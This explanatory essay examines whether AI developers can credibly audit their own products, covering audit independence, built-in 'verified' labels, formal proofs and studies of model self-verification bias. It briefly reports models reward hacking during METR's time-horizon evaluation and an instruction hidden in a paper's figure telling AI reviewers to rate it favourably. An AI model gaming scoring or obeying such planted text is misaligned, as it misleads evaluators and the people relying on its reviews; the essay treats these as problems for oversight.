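# Can AI Developers Credibly Audit Their Own Products? Self-Verification and Independent Evaluation

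## What does it mean to audit an AI product credibly?

An AI audit is an examination of an AI system, or of the company behind it, to find out whether claims about it are true and whether it meets a stated standard. Developers, the companies that train AI models and sell or host products based on them, do much of this work themselves. They test new models for dangerous abilities before release and publish results. They can also build a check into the product that marks an answer "verified" before the user sees it. Outside bodies, including nonprofits, government institutes and accounting firms, examine the same models and companies. People disagree about how much to trust a developer's findings about its own product and what an outsider's findings add.

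The question became a matter of US policy in September 2026, when six AI companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House covering internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). On 6 December, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reported that the labs had agreed to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month. As Desai (2026) pointed out in *Schellman CEO*, the accord does not define who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai runs a firm that sells AI assurance and would probably gain from a stricter definition, but the accord is public, so readers can check the claim themselves.

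### Answers, models and companies

The words "verified" and "audited" can refer to a single answer, to a model or to a whole company.

Suppose an AI legal research assistant quotes a court judgment, and a second program looks up the judgment and confirms that it contains the quoted sentence. Products with a built-in "verified" label work at this level, called output verification. The check covers only that quotation. It does not establish whether the judgment supports the assistant's argument or whether the assistant will invent a case in its next reply.

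An evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do, usually with a fixed method and a reported result. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task, measured in human working time, that it can complete at a given level of reliability. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports that METR's first estimate for GPT-5.4 was roughly 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of the successes came from reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in the task or the scoring instead of doing the work. Excluding those successes lowered the estimate to about 6 hours, so even with a fixed method, the result depended on someone's judgment about which successes to count.

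At the company level, the examiner looks at practices, such as who decides on a release, how staff guard the model against theft, and what happens after an incident. For instance, METR reviewed a report that Anthropic wrote on the risk of sabotage by its own models. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* proposes further questions of this kind, including whether the AI agents a developer runs internally could cause serious harm without being caught. Testing the model alone could not settle that, because the answer also depends on the company's monitoring.

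A good audit result at one level does not guarantee a good result at another. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "abstraction error" for judging a whole organisation by one part, such as a component tested in isolation. It notes that a model can cause harm even if the company never releases it. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about how systems are used. It argues that a finding should cover one version of a system in one setting, and should lapse when either changes. An employer might use the same model to draft emails and to screen job applicants, and only the screening may need an outside examiner.

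The vocabulary is still unsettled. For Brundage and colleagues, verification means confirming a specific claim, such as the amount of computing power used in training, while evaluation means measuring or analysing a system's or organisation's properties. They say an audit can include both, and they grade audits on a scale of AI Assurance Levels according to how much the auditor takes on trust. Buck, a researcher at the nonprofit Redwood Research, finds it odd to use one term for so much. Producing a new fact, for example by attacking a company's security, takes different skills from judging whether a body of evidence supports a conclusion, and Buck doubts that the same organisation should do both. The distinction also matters for credibility, because an auditor who only analyses evidence that the company supplied can catch bad reasoning but may never learn what the company left out.

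### Who examines, and who controls the examiner

Product testing has standard terms for the examiner's relationship to the product. *Conformity Assessment Basics*, from the US standards institute NIST, defines the first party as the supplier, the second party as the purchaser or user, and the third party as an independent body with no interest in the transaction between them. A developer that tests its own model is therefore a first party, and a bank that tries out a chatbot before buying it is a second party.

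A firm that the developer hires is harder to classify. Advocacy groups quoted in a footnote to NTIA's *Facilitate Internal and Independent Evaluations* (2024) class contracted vendors as second-party auditors, whereas most of the AI literature would call them third parties. Some companies also describe their internal audit departments as independent. Brundage and colleagues reject this description because such a department may have some freedom from the product teams, but too little to give outsiders credible assurance. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from the developers' industry body, lists three functions for outside assessors: confirming the developer's work, testing the model by different methods, and supplying expertise or extra staff. An outsider who only supplies extra staff improves the developer's own testing but does not make it more independent.

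Calling an evaluation "independent" is less informative than it appears. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2026) uses the term for evaluations in which the evaluators can use their own judgment about methods and interpretation, and can report what they find, without undue influence from the developer or from whoever provides the computers and other resources. Kalkar and colleagues observe that the leading developers largely control what gets assessed, who does the testing, who pays, what is published and how people interpret it. For any given evaluation, then, one can ask who pays, who selects the evaluator, who sets the method, who controls access and who controls publication, and the answers often differ.

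Payment is the most familiar of these. METR accepts no compensation for its evaluations, but companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it access to models and free use of them. When a company does pay, Brundage and colleagues want the fee to be the same whatever the result, but they add that this is not enough because the auditor may still hope for another contract. The prospect of a job with the company can also give an evaluator a financial interest. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) criticises AEF-1, an early independence standard for AI evaluators, because its employment check misses pending job offers from the company being evaluated.

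Choosing the evaluator gives a company influence over an audit before any work begins. Outside evaluations typically happen when a developer opts in or commissions them, so an evaluator known for being harsh may never be hired. Brundage and colleagues report that letting companies choose their own auditors has caused recurring problems in other industries.

Control of the method matters because the method changes the result. In a test of hacking skill by the UK's AI Security Institute, raising a model's budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the units of text that a model processes) improved its performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the upper limit. An examiner with a small budget would have reported that the model was less dangerous. OpenAI, which cites this result, asks evaluators of its models' capabilities to run at least a baseline test in Codex, its own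 coding tool. This request lets the developer shape the method, but here it seems to work against the company's interest in looking safe, because a weaker setup would hide some of what the model can do.

The difference between taking part in an audit and controlling it is clearest in access and publication. Adan and colleagues describe a joint exercise in 2025 in which Kenya's AI Safety Institute wrote new tasks on fraud and phishing, translated test data into Kiswahili and contributed to the analysis. Singapore and the United Kingdom led the exercise, and the published record shows no sign that Kenya ran the models itself. Whether it could have repeated the test alone is unknown. Contracts between developers and evaluators are usually confidential, and readers of a published audit can rarely tell whether somebody softened or withheld a bad finding. Buck uses the term "evidence-laundering"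 for a report whose conclusion rests on facts that the report does not state. Buck does not mean the term as an insult, and protecting trade secrets may require the practice, but readers of such a report can rely only on the examiner's independence and competence.

### The developer's advantages and the homework objection

Critics sometimes underestimate the case for built-in verification. A developer has the training data and the model, including versions it never releases, and can see what users ask and where the answers go wrong. It can check every answer before the user sees it, which would be very hard for an outside body to do at the same scale. The people who find a fault work alongside those who can retrain the model or change the product, whereas an outsider can usually only report the fault and rely on the developer to fix it. The Frontier Model Forum accordingly holds that outside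 assessments complement internal safety work and do not replace it.

Critics object that a company that checks its own product is grading its own homework. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) gave an early official statement of this objection in *Independent Evaluations*, part of its AI accountability report of 27 March 2024. The agency judged self-assessments "unlikely to be sufficient" because companies may evaluate themselves more leniently than outsiders would. It quoted the engineering association IEEE, which had called letting developers certify their own software "a clear conflict of interest".

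In the same chapter, NTIA acknowledged that self-assessment benefits from access to the relevant material and that internal evaluation was the more mature practice in 2024. It also took seriously an argument from the software industry that forcing companies to publish their self-assessments could make those assessments less thorough, since a company has a reason to avoid finding problems it would have to disclose. The agency recommended a mix of internal and independent evaluation, and thought that outside examination might be necessary for the riskiest systems.

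Brundage and colleagues distinguish two weaknesses in self-assessment. Developers may fail to foresee the risks of their own systems, partly because close-knit teams talk themselves out of doubts. They also want to release on time, which puts pressure on safety staff to narrow a test or sign off early. Only the second weakness is a conflict of interest, so even an honest developer could have the first. Outsiders may be free of the conflict but see too little to find the faults. An audit is worth little unless the examiner is both able to find faults and willing to report them. Those who favor developer audits mostly point to the developer's ability, while critics mostly question its willingness.

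### How far a verdict should move a reader

A verdict's credibility can be defined fairly exactly as the amount by which it should change a reasonable reader's estimate of the probability that something is wrong. Suppose, as an invented example, that one release in ten has a serious fault. A disinterested examiner passes 98% of sound releases and 20% of faulty ones. An interested examiner, who wants the release to go ahead, passes 99.9% of sound releases and 70% of faulty ones. Over 10,000 releases, 1,000 of them faulty, the two examiners would reach the following verdicts.

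| | Disinterested examiner | Interested examiner |
|---|---|---|
| Sound releases that pass | 8,820 | 8,991 |
| Faulty releases that pass | 200 | 700 |
| Chance of a fault after a pass | 2.2% | 7.2% |
| Sound releases that fail | 180 | 9 |
| Faulty releases that fail | 800 | 300 |
| Chance of a fault after a fail | 82% | 97% |

If a release has a 10% chance of being faulty before any verdict, a pass from an independent examiner lowers that chance to 2.2%, while a pass from an examiner with a stake in the result lowers it only to 7.2%. The examiner with a stake passes faulty releases about 0.7 times as often as sound ones, so its pass hardly distinguishes between them. Its fail, however, is stronger evidence than the independent examiner's. It fails 30% of faulty releases and 0.1% of sound ones, a ratio of 300 to 1, compared with 40 to 1 for the independent examiner. A developer's audit of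 its own product is therefore strong evidence when it reports a fault but weak evidence when it reports a pass.

The second half of that conclusion depends on the developer gaining nothing from a false alarm. This may not always be true, since a frightening test result can also make a model look powerful. If the interested examiner wrongly failed 2% of sound releases, as the disinterested one does, a release that failed would have only about a 63% chance of being faulty.

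The example also assumes that both examiners publish everything. If a developer withholds its failures, the public sees only the passes. Freedman and Hadfield (2026) point out that the public knows about the hacking incidents OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed in the summer of 2026 only because the companies chose to disclose them. Freedman heads Fathom, a group that promotes independent verification bodies, but one can accept this observation without agreeing with that remedy. The disclosures deserve belief, but they don't show how many other incidents went unreported.

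By this arithmetic, being an outsider does not in itself make an examiner's pass more credible. An examiner's false acceptance rate is the share of faulty releases it passes, and poor access or too little time can raise that rate just as a conflict of interest can. If the disinterested examiner missed about 69% of faults instead of 20%, its pass would be no better evidence than the developer's. Even an outside firm may belong in the right-hand column if it hopes for a renewed contract.

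Developers do not always overstate their own results. The research group Epoch AI compared the scores developers reported on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, with its own runs of the test on leading models released between 2023 and 2025. Most scores matched closely, and Epoch AI concluded that systematic over-estimation was rare. But outsiders can rerun GPQA, so a developer that inflated its score would risk being caught. A company that overstated how well it monitors its internal agents would face much less risk, because few people outside the company could repeat the check.

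## What can a built-in "verified" label certify?

A "verified" label may be based on a second model's opinion, a search for a source, a logical proof or a record of where a file came from. These checks establish different things, and most don't show that an answer is true. Users can repeat some of them but have to trust the developer on others.

### Review by a second model

In March 2026 Microsoft introduced Critique, a review step in Researcher, the part of Microsoft 365 Copilot that writes reports from the web and a user's work files. OpenAI's GPT researches and drafts a report. Anthropic's Claude then checks whether the sources are reputable, whether the draft answers the whole request, and whether each key claim has a precise citation. According to Microsoft's announcement, *Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher* (gauravanand, 2026), Claude then produces the improved report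 that the user receives. Microsoft's help page describes that report as "more reliable and easier to trust". Microsoft's product roadmap (2026) lists general release for December 2026.

Critique is closer to editing than to certification. Claude can reword a doubtful claim, remove it or look for better support, but Microsoft doesn't mention giving users a list of the claims Claude could not confirm. A companion mode called Council gives users more of this information. GPT and Claude each write a full report, and another model summarises where the two agree and differ. A disagreement gives the user a reason to look more closely. Agreement is weaker evidence, because both models may have relied on the same mistaken web page.

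Microsoft's evidence for Critique is a score on DRACO, a benchmark of 100 research tasks. Researcher with Critique scored 57.4, against 42.7 for Claude Opus 4.6 working alone with web search and code tools. Each task has an average of about 39 weighted criteria, and a judge model marks each one as met or unmet. Some weights are negative, down to −500 for a dangerous medical recommendation. The score is the total weight of the criteria met, divided by the total of the positive weights, with a minimum of zero. A report that earned 150 of 200 available points but incurred a 50-point penalty would score 50%.

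Only about half of the criteria behind the score of 57.4 concern factual accuracy, and the rest cover depth, presentation and citations, so the score doesn't mean that 57.4% of the claims were true. It also doesn't measure how often Claude lets a false claim through, which a user would need to know before relying on a "verified" label.

The benchmark, *DRACO* (Zhong and colleagues, 2026), comes from a competitor. HBS AI Institute lists its authors as one Harvard Business School professor and staff of Perplexity, which sells its own research product. Zhong and colleagues took the tasks from Perplexity users' requests and worked on the criteria with a firm called The LLM Data Company and 26 domain experts. Perplexity's product came first, although one step in the design worked against it. When Perplexity's system scored above 90% on a task, the task went back to the expert for revision. This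 happened to about 45% of the tasks.

Microsoft ran its own product and arranged the grading, although it did not write the questions. It used OpenAI's GPT-5.2 as the judge, so one OpenAI model graded reports that another had drafted. Zhong and colleagues published scores that show how much the choice of judge matters.

| System | Judge: Gemini 3 Pro | Judge: GPT-5.2 | Judge: Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
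| Perplexity with Claude Opus 4.6 | 70.5 | 50.4 | 75.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 alone | 59.8 | 42.7 | 70.1 |
| OpenAI Deep Research (o3) | 52.1 | 31.7 | 49.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 alone | 46.7 | 31.9 | 58.7 |

GPT-5.2 was the strictest of the three judges, so Microsoft did not choose the one likely to give it the highest score. The top four systems kept their order under every judge, but the order below them changed. Claude Opus 4.5 was five points behind OpenAI's system when Google's model judged, and nine points ahead when Anthropic's did. This doesn't prove that judges favour their own developer's models, but it is a reason to want more than one judge, and Microsoft reported only one.

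The gap of almost 15 points between 57.4 and 42.7 also overstates what the review adds, because Researcher is a complete research system and Claude Opus 4.6 ran as a standard model with tools. Microsoft's comparison of Researcher with and without Critique is more informative. Adding the reviewer raised the score for factual accuracy by 2.58, for breadth and depth by 3.33 and for presentation by 3.04. The gains were statistically significant in eight of the ten subject areas, but not in academic research. A second model seems to make these reports somewhat better, which is useful in a product but much less than verification.

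### Checks on sources

Suppose a report states that a drug halves the risk of stroke and cites a trial. A program can look up the trial's identifier, compare the cited title and authors with the record, and search the trial's text for any sentence the report quotes. These checks need no judgment, so two people who run them should get the same answer.

Checks that cited papers exist would catch a fault that is becoming more common. Retraction Watch, a news site that covers flawed research, described an audit by Maxim Topaz and colleagues of nearly 2.5 million biomedical papers. About one in 277 papers from the first seven weeks of 2026 cited a paper that did not exist, compared with one in 2,828 in 2023.

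Whether a passage supports a sentence is harder to check. If the trial enrolled only men over 60 and the report says "patients", a reader has to decide how much that matters. Developers can have a model decide instead, but the model must read the source, so whoever wrote the source can try to influence it. In *‘Give this paper a good review’*, Retraction Watch reported that the research sleuth Nick Brown had found an instruction hidden in a figure, in tiny type that matched the colour of the graph. It told any AI reading the paper to review it favourably. The target was a journal's peer review, but the same trick might work on a product that asks a model to check citations, though not on a plain text search, which doesn't follow instructions.

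A source can also pass all of these checks and be wrong. Weikuan Gu, a medical researcher at the University of Tennessee, and colleagues asked ChatGPT questions based on 21 retracted papers about medical imaging. According to an article in the AI Incident Database, the answers referred to retracted papers in five cases and advised caution in only three. The papers were real, so they would have passed a check for existence. Checking a list of retractions would help, but it would miss mistaken papers that nobody has retracted. "Source found" or "the cited passage supports this sentence" would be an accurate label for such checks, whereas "verified" suggests that someone has also checked whether the source is correct.

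### Rules and proofs

Amazon Web Services (AWS) runs Bedrock, a cloud service that companies use to build products on models from several developers. Axios' *Why AI is still making things up* (2025) reported AWS's claim that Bedrock's filters, called Guardrails, can catch over 75% of hallucinated responses. If that is accurate, up to a quarter still get through. If one answer in ten were hallucinated and the filters never blocked a good one, up to about 2.7% of the answers that reached users would be hallucinated. The 75% figure also doesn't measure how many good answers the filters block.

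Automated Reasoning checks, a part of Guardrails, use formal logic. A company uploads a document such as its leave policy, and the service turns it into formal rules, which the company should review. When a chatbot answers a question, a language model translates the question and answer into the same formal terms. A program called a solver then looks for a case in which the rules and the stated facts hold but the answer is false. If no such case exists, the answer follows from the policy.

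For example, a policy might grant parental leave to employees who work full-time and have been with the company for at least 12 months, and to nobody else. An employee writes that she has been there for 14 months, and the chatbot replies that she qualifies. The solver finds a counterexample, a part-time employee with 14 months of service. The answer is compatible with the policy but does not follow from it. If she had also written that she works full-time, there would be no counterexample, and the check would return "valid".

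The logical step is exact, but the steps around it can introduce errors. The service may have misstated the policy when it drafted the rules, the language model may mistranslate the question, and the policy itself may be out of date or unlawful. AWS advertised "up to 99% verification accuracy" when it released the feature in August 2025, but that is the best case, and a company with a badly written policy should probably expect less. Here, "valid" means that the answer, as translated, follows from the rules the company approved.

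Mathematics allows a stronger check. Lean, a programming language and proof assistant introduced in 2013, lets an author write both a theorem and its proof as code. A program called the kernel then checks each step and rejects the proof if any step does not follow. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) presents Lean as an answer to a "trust bottleneck" in mathematics, where no researcher can personally check every result. De Moura (2026), Lean's creator, emphasised in the talk *Lean* that the kernel is small and that users can export proofs and check them independently.

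This is why a Lean certificate requires no trust in the company that issued it. OpenAI has a strong interest in announcing new theorems, but that interest doesn't affect which proofs the kernel accepts when a rival runs it. If the earlier comparison of interested and disinterested examiners were repeated with Lean proofs, both groups would get the same results. A Critique report can't be checked this way, because a user who asked Claude to review the draft again would only get another opinion.

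On 1 August 2026, OpenAI published ten results on problems that had been open for at least a decade, each with a Lean proof, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*. Its 6 October release was far larger, with 722 manuscripts reporting progress on 372 problems. *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on Xena, a blog by mathematicians who use Lean, reports that only about 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code, which is roughly 325 with code and 397 without.

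A day later, OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that two others depended on. Xena notes that none of the three had Lean code.

The numbers alone are weak evidence that Lean would have helped, because the three papers shared a single error and a manuscript picked at random had a 55% chance of lacking code anyway. The better reason to think so is that Lean's kernel would have rejected a proof with an invalid step, whoever wrote it. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts, and the changes included repaired proofs, corrected statements and clearer hypotheses.

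Corrected statements point to the main task that Lean leaves to people, which is checking that the formal statement means what the paper claims. The kernel confirms only that the code proves the formal statement. In Lean, subtracting 3 from 2 gives 0 if both are natural numbers, so a formula copied faithfully from a paper can mean something different in code. A mistake in the hypotheses can also make a theorem empty. If the formal version of a claim about even numbers accidentally required each number to be odd too, no number would qualify, and the proof would be trivial.

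A careful reader therefore compiles the code, uses Lean to list the axioms the proof depends on, and compares the statement and its definitions with the paper. Xena considers these checks necessary when an AI wrote the code, and reported on 12 November that nobody had yet run them systematically on OpenAI's October release. The kernel can also have faults. Lean has had a soundness bug, a flaw that can let it accept a false proof. Running a second, separately written checker reduces that risk, because a false proof would have to pass both.

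Readers still have much less to check than they would in an ordinary proof. A mathematician who would need weeks to follow a long argument may be able to read its formal statement in an hour, if the definitions are familiar. Few other AI outputs can benefit in this way. For example, nobody can express "this is a fair summary of the evidence" as a formal statement that a kernel could test.

### Marks of origin

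Some labels concern where an image, video or text came from. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, maintains a standard under which a camera or an image generator attaches a signed record to a file. The record lists which tool made the file and what edits followed, and software can use the signature to detect tampering. SynthID, from Google DeepMind, instead adds a watermark by making small changes to the content itself, such as the pixels of an image, in a pattern that a detector can recognise. Taking a screenshot removes a C2PA record but is less likely to remove a watermark in the pixels.

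Either mark, if valid, supports only a claim about which tool or company produced the file. It does not certify that the content is accurate. A photograph of a flood keeps a valid record of its origin even when someone posts it with the wrong date and city, and an AI-generated diagram of the heart may be anatomically correct.

Platforms often don't show the public even that claim. Reporters at Indicator, which investigates digital deception, posted 516 AI-generated images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube over three weeks. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, or about 33%. Pinterest did best, at 55%. Google and Meta regularly failed to label content from their own AI tools, and TikTok labelled only content made with its own tool. Andy Parsons, who works on the C2PA standard at Adobe, told the reporters that many platforms read C2PA data but sometimes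 use it internally without displaying it.

At that rate, a viewer can infer very little from a missing label. If half the images in a feed were AI-generated and the platform never mislabelled a real one, an unlabelled image would still have about a 40% chance of being AI-generated. The audit took place before labelling rules in California and the European Union were due to apply in summer 2026, so the platforms may have improved since. The audit remains a good example of what outsiders can find with ordinary accounts and a few weeks' work. The companies that commented did not dispute the results.

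### How readers respond

A precise label helps little if readers take it to mean something broader. Bailey (2025), in *AI 'Trustwashing' Changes How Consumers Judge Credibility*, argues that people treat fluent writing as a sign of truth, and trust AI answers more when they appear in familiar tools such as email programs and document editors. This is an opinion piece, but DRACO's results suggest why relying on fluency would be risky. With Gemini as judge, the best system scored 90.3 for presentation and only 67.9 for factual accuracy.

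Experiments on citations support the same conclusion. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) showed people chatbot answers with zero, one or five citations, some relevant and others random. People trusted the answers more when they had citations, even random ones, but those who checked the citations trusted the answers less. Citations can therefore reassure readers even when no check has taken place.

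People also read labels of origin as judgments about accuracy. Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated, even if true or human-made*, ran two experiments with 4,976 participants in the United States and Britain. Participants rated headlines labeled "AI-generated" as less accurate, whether the headlines were true or false and whether a human or an AI had written them. The effect was about a third as large as that of a "false" label. So a correct label of origin may still make some people doubt a true statement.

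Labels can also change how people see the unlabeled items around them. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020), in *The Implied Truth Effect*, tested warnings on false news headlines. In one experiment, people who saw no labels were willing to share 29.8% of the false headlines. When the researchers stamped some of the false headlines "FALSE", people were willing to share 16.1% of those, but 36.2% of the false headlines without a stamp. Some participants apparently took a missing warning to mean that a headline had passed a check.

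When the researchers also stamped true headlines "TRUE", the effect on the unstamped false headlines disappeared. With both stamps in use, a headline without one was more obviously unchecked. The study used news headlines, not answers from an AI product, so the size of the effect may not carry over. But a product that flags only doubtful sentences probably encourages the same mistake. Marking each sentence as passed, failed or unchecked would be a sensible way to avoid it.

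## How well do AI models check their own answers?

When a "verified" label depends on a model's opinion, the simplest option is to ask the model that wrote the answer. In self-verification, the model receives the question and its own earlier answer and judges whether the answer is correct. This can work, partly because checking is sometimes easier than solving. Solving a Sudoku takes some search, but anyone can check a finished grid by looking at each row, column and box. A model may also make random mistakes, as a person does when miscopying a digit, and a second check will often catch them.

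A model that rechecks its answer is less likely to catch errors that come from its training. Suppose the training data repeated a false date for a treaty many times. The model gives that date, then relies on the same data to check it and finds nothing wrong. Another model that learned from much of the same text may also accept the date. Such errors are correlated, meaning two models make the same mistake more often than they would if they erred independently.

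### Errors that a model repeats

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how often a model repeats the same wrong answer. They asked Qwen and Llama models of several sizes trivia and science questions, and drew 15 more answers for each question a model got wrong. If all 16 answers meant the same thing, they called the error self-consistent. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between attempts than smaller models did, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more. As models grow, asking again therefore fails to expose a larger share of their remaining errors.

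Some error detectors sample several answers to the same question and treat disagreement among them as a sign of error. For Llama 3.1 8B on science questions, one such detector scored 0.88 on errors that varied across samples but 0.46 on errors the model repeated, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

Another model often answers these questions correctly or makes a different mistake. Llama 3.1 70B consistently repeated Qwen2.5-14B's wrong answer on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen always gave the same wrong answer. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) cites a less encouraging result from Kim and colleagues, who analysed more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, and larger, more accurate models had more similar errors.

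These figures are compatible because Kim and colleagues counted only questions that both models got wrong, while Tan and colleagues also counted those that the second model got right. Multiple-choice tests also have few wrong answers to choose from. With four options, two models that each picked a wrong one at random would agree a third of the time. A second model can therefore answer many questions that the first gets wrong, but when both are wrong, they may well make the same mistake.

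A second model can help check an answer without giving an explicit verdict. In *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, Gorbett and Jana (2026) ran one model's answer through a second model and measured how improbable each token was under the second model. In their example, Llama 3 8B's answer incorrectly gives 1942 as the year the United States entered the Second World War, and Qwen2.5 7B assigns a low probability to "1942". On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, this signal averaged 0.73 on the same scale, compared with 0.59 for the first model's own uncertainty. However, the first model's own uncertainty was the better signal for some pairs of models on trivia questions that came with a reference text.

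### Verifier gain

For a program that checks answers, the false acceptance rate is the share of wrong answers that it accepts. To find out how much the checker helps, one also needs to know how often the solver, the model that wrote the answers, was right to begin with. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, combine these in a measure called verifier gain, which is the checker's precision minus the solver's accuracy. Precision is the share of accepted answers that are correct. If the solver is right with probability *p*, and the checker accepts a share *t* of right answers and a share *f* of wrong ones, then

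precision = *pt* / (*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*), and verifier gain = precision − *p*.

Suppose a solver is right 80% of the time. Two checkers each accept 95% of its right answers, but the lenient one accepts 70% of its wrong answers and the strict one accepts 30%. For 1,000 answers, the results would be as follows.

| | Lenient checker | Strict checker |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 760 | 760 |
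| Wrong answers accepted | 140 | 60 |
| Accepted answers that are correct | 84.4% | 92.7% |
| Verifier gain | 4.4 points | 12.7 points |
| Verdicts that are correct | 82% | 90% |

The last row shows why a checker's accuracy can mislead. The lenient checker gives the correct verdict 82% of the time, but a program that accepted every answer would be right 80% of the time and have no gain. The gain also shrinks as the solver improves. If the solver were right 95% of the time, the lenient checker would add only 1.3 points.

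Verifier gain applies to a system that discards each rejected answer and asks the solver again until the checker accepts one. Lu and colleagues ran this procedure with 144 pairings of 12 models, allowing up to ten attempts per question. The formula for verifier gain predicted the actual improvement, and predicted it better with ten attempts than with three.

### Checking oneself, a relative or a stranger

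The full study covered 37 open-weight models (ones anyone can download and run) and nine benchmarks, ranging from Sudoku and school mathematics to common sense and graduate-level science. Lu and colleagues had models check their own answers, those of other models in their family, and those of models in other families. Self-checking gave the smallest gains and cross-family checking the largest. Models that were better at solving problems did not gain more from checking themselves, and they were more likely to accept a wrong answer if it came from themselves or another model in their family.

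The researchers counted the raw version of a model and the version with further training as separate families, so a "cross-family" check could involve two versions of Llama 3. All the models they labelled DeepSeek had also started out as Qwen models. These overlaps probably make the benefit of an unrelated checker look smaller than it is. But the comparison may exaggerate that benefit for strong models. When the strongest model checks other families, it is checking weaker solvers, which leave more room for improvement and may make more obvious mistakes.

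The researchers also compared 12 of the models in pairs, measuring how similar each pair's solutions were. The more similar the solutions, the more wrong answers the checker accepted, even when the two models came from different families. This fits the explanation that a checker tends to accept errors it could have made itself.

Self-checking can add little even when a model's answers are good, because a model that already checks its work while solving may have few errors left to find afterwards. Phrases such as "let me check" or "wait" appeared in 96% of the Qwen3 models' solutions, compared with 1–2% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. If a developer adds a separate self-check to a model that already does this, and advertises it, the new feature may mostly repeat what the model did before.

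Checking their own answers helped models most with mathematics and logic puzzles, and least when they had to recall facts. To check an answer about whether two drugs interact, for example, a model needs much the same knowledge as it needed to answer the question. Products that give medical or legal answers from memory are therefore poor candidates for self-verification, although looking up a source can supply knowledge the model lacks.

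### The case of medical images

In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that models that answer questions about medical images were especially poor at checking their own answers. They tested six open-weight models on five datasets. Each model answered a question about an image, then received the image, the question and its answer in a fresh session and judged whether the answer was correct. On average, the models accepted 71.0% of their wrong answers. Overall, 48.5% of their verdicts were wrong.

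A checker that accepts nearly every answer will accept its own errors even if it doesn't favor them. To test for favoritism, Jin and colleagues had each model judge wrong answers from all six models without showing which model had written them. Their statistical analysis accounted for differences in how lenient the checkers were and how convincing each model's errors were. All six models were still more likely to accept their own errors, with odds between 2.3 and 8.5 times as high. At those odds, a checker that would accept half of another model's comparable errors would accept about 70% to 90% of its own.

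Two obvious remedies did little. When asked to answer again without seeing their first answer, the models produced the same error or one compatible with it in 79.0% of the wrong cases. Methods that strengthen a model's attention to the image made it somewhat stricter, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Feeding the verdicts back to the model as guidance lowered average accuracy from 41.2% to 38.6% over five rounds.

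The researchers then designed a procedure called MirageCheck, which uses the same model at every step but controls what information it receives. Suppose the model has answered that a mass is in the left lung, and has accepted that answer. In a fresh session, it answers the question again, this time with the right lung. The procedure turns the difference between the two answers into a neutral question, "Which side is the mass on?" In another session, the model receives only the image and this question, and records an observation. In the last step, the model receives that record with the two answers in random order and judges which answer the record supports. The original answer stands only if the record supports it.

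Jin and colleagues report that MirageCheck cut false acceptance by 14.6 percentage points compared with the strongest rival method. The averages in their results table imply a larger cut of about 19 points, from 58.9% to 39.5%. Plain self-checking had a false acceptance rate of 72.9% in the same table. These results are good evidence that a developer can reduce false acceptance without an outsider or even a second model.

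But the averages also imply that MirageCheck accepted fewer right answers, about 62% compared with about 84% for plain self-checking. At these rates, if a solver is right 41% of the time, roughly 45% of accepted answers would be correct after plain self-checking and 52% after MirageCheck. A "verified" label would be indefensible if almost half the answers that carried it were wrong. However, medical images are a hard case. In a smaller comparison, five models accepted wrong answers 22 to 34 percentage points more often on medical images than on general ones.

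### Do models favour their own work?

A model checking answers may also favour its own output (self-preference) or that of models from the same family (family preference) for reasons unrelated to correctness. These tendencies matter most when a model acts as a judge, comparing or grading answers, as in the DRACO benchmark. Shared errors are a separate problem, because a judge with no favouritism can still pass its own mistake if it lacks the knowledge to recognise it.

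Favouritism is hard to measure because a good model may deserve the high marks it gives itself. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) dealt with this by comparing different judges of the same answers. Models from four open-weight families judged pairs of answers to 194 prompts, with each pair shown in both orders. No model judged its own answers, only those of other models in its family and of other families. The table gives each family's average share of favourable verdicts, counting a tie as half.

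| Family that wrote the answer | Judge from the same family | Average of the other three judges | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 |
| Gemma 2 | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 |

Compared with the other judges, the Qwen and Yi judges favoured their own families by the same amount. The other judges also chose Qwen's answers more often than not, and they chose Yi's much less often than the Yi judge did. Without this comparison, the Qwen judge would appear biased and the Yi judge fair.

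This may be partly because judges favor familiar text. On average, a judge assigned about twice as much probability to each token of an answer from its own model family as to each token of an unrelated model's answer. Adjusting for this difference reduced the measured family effect by 61%, though that doesn't prove that familiarity caused the effect. In the same experiment, the judge's choice changed in 55.4% of cases when the researchers swapped the order of the two answers.

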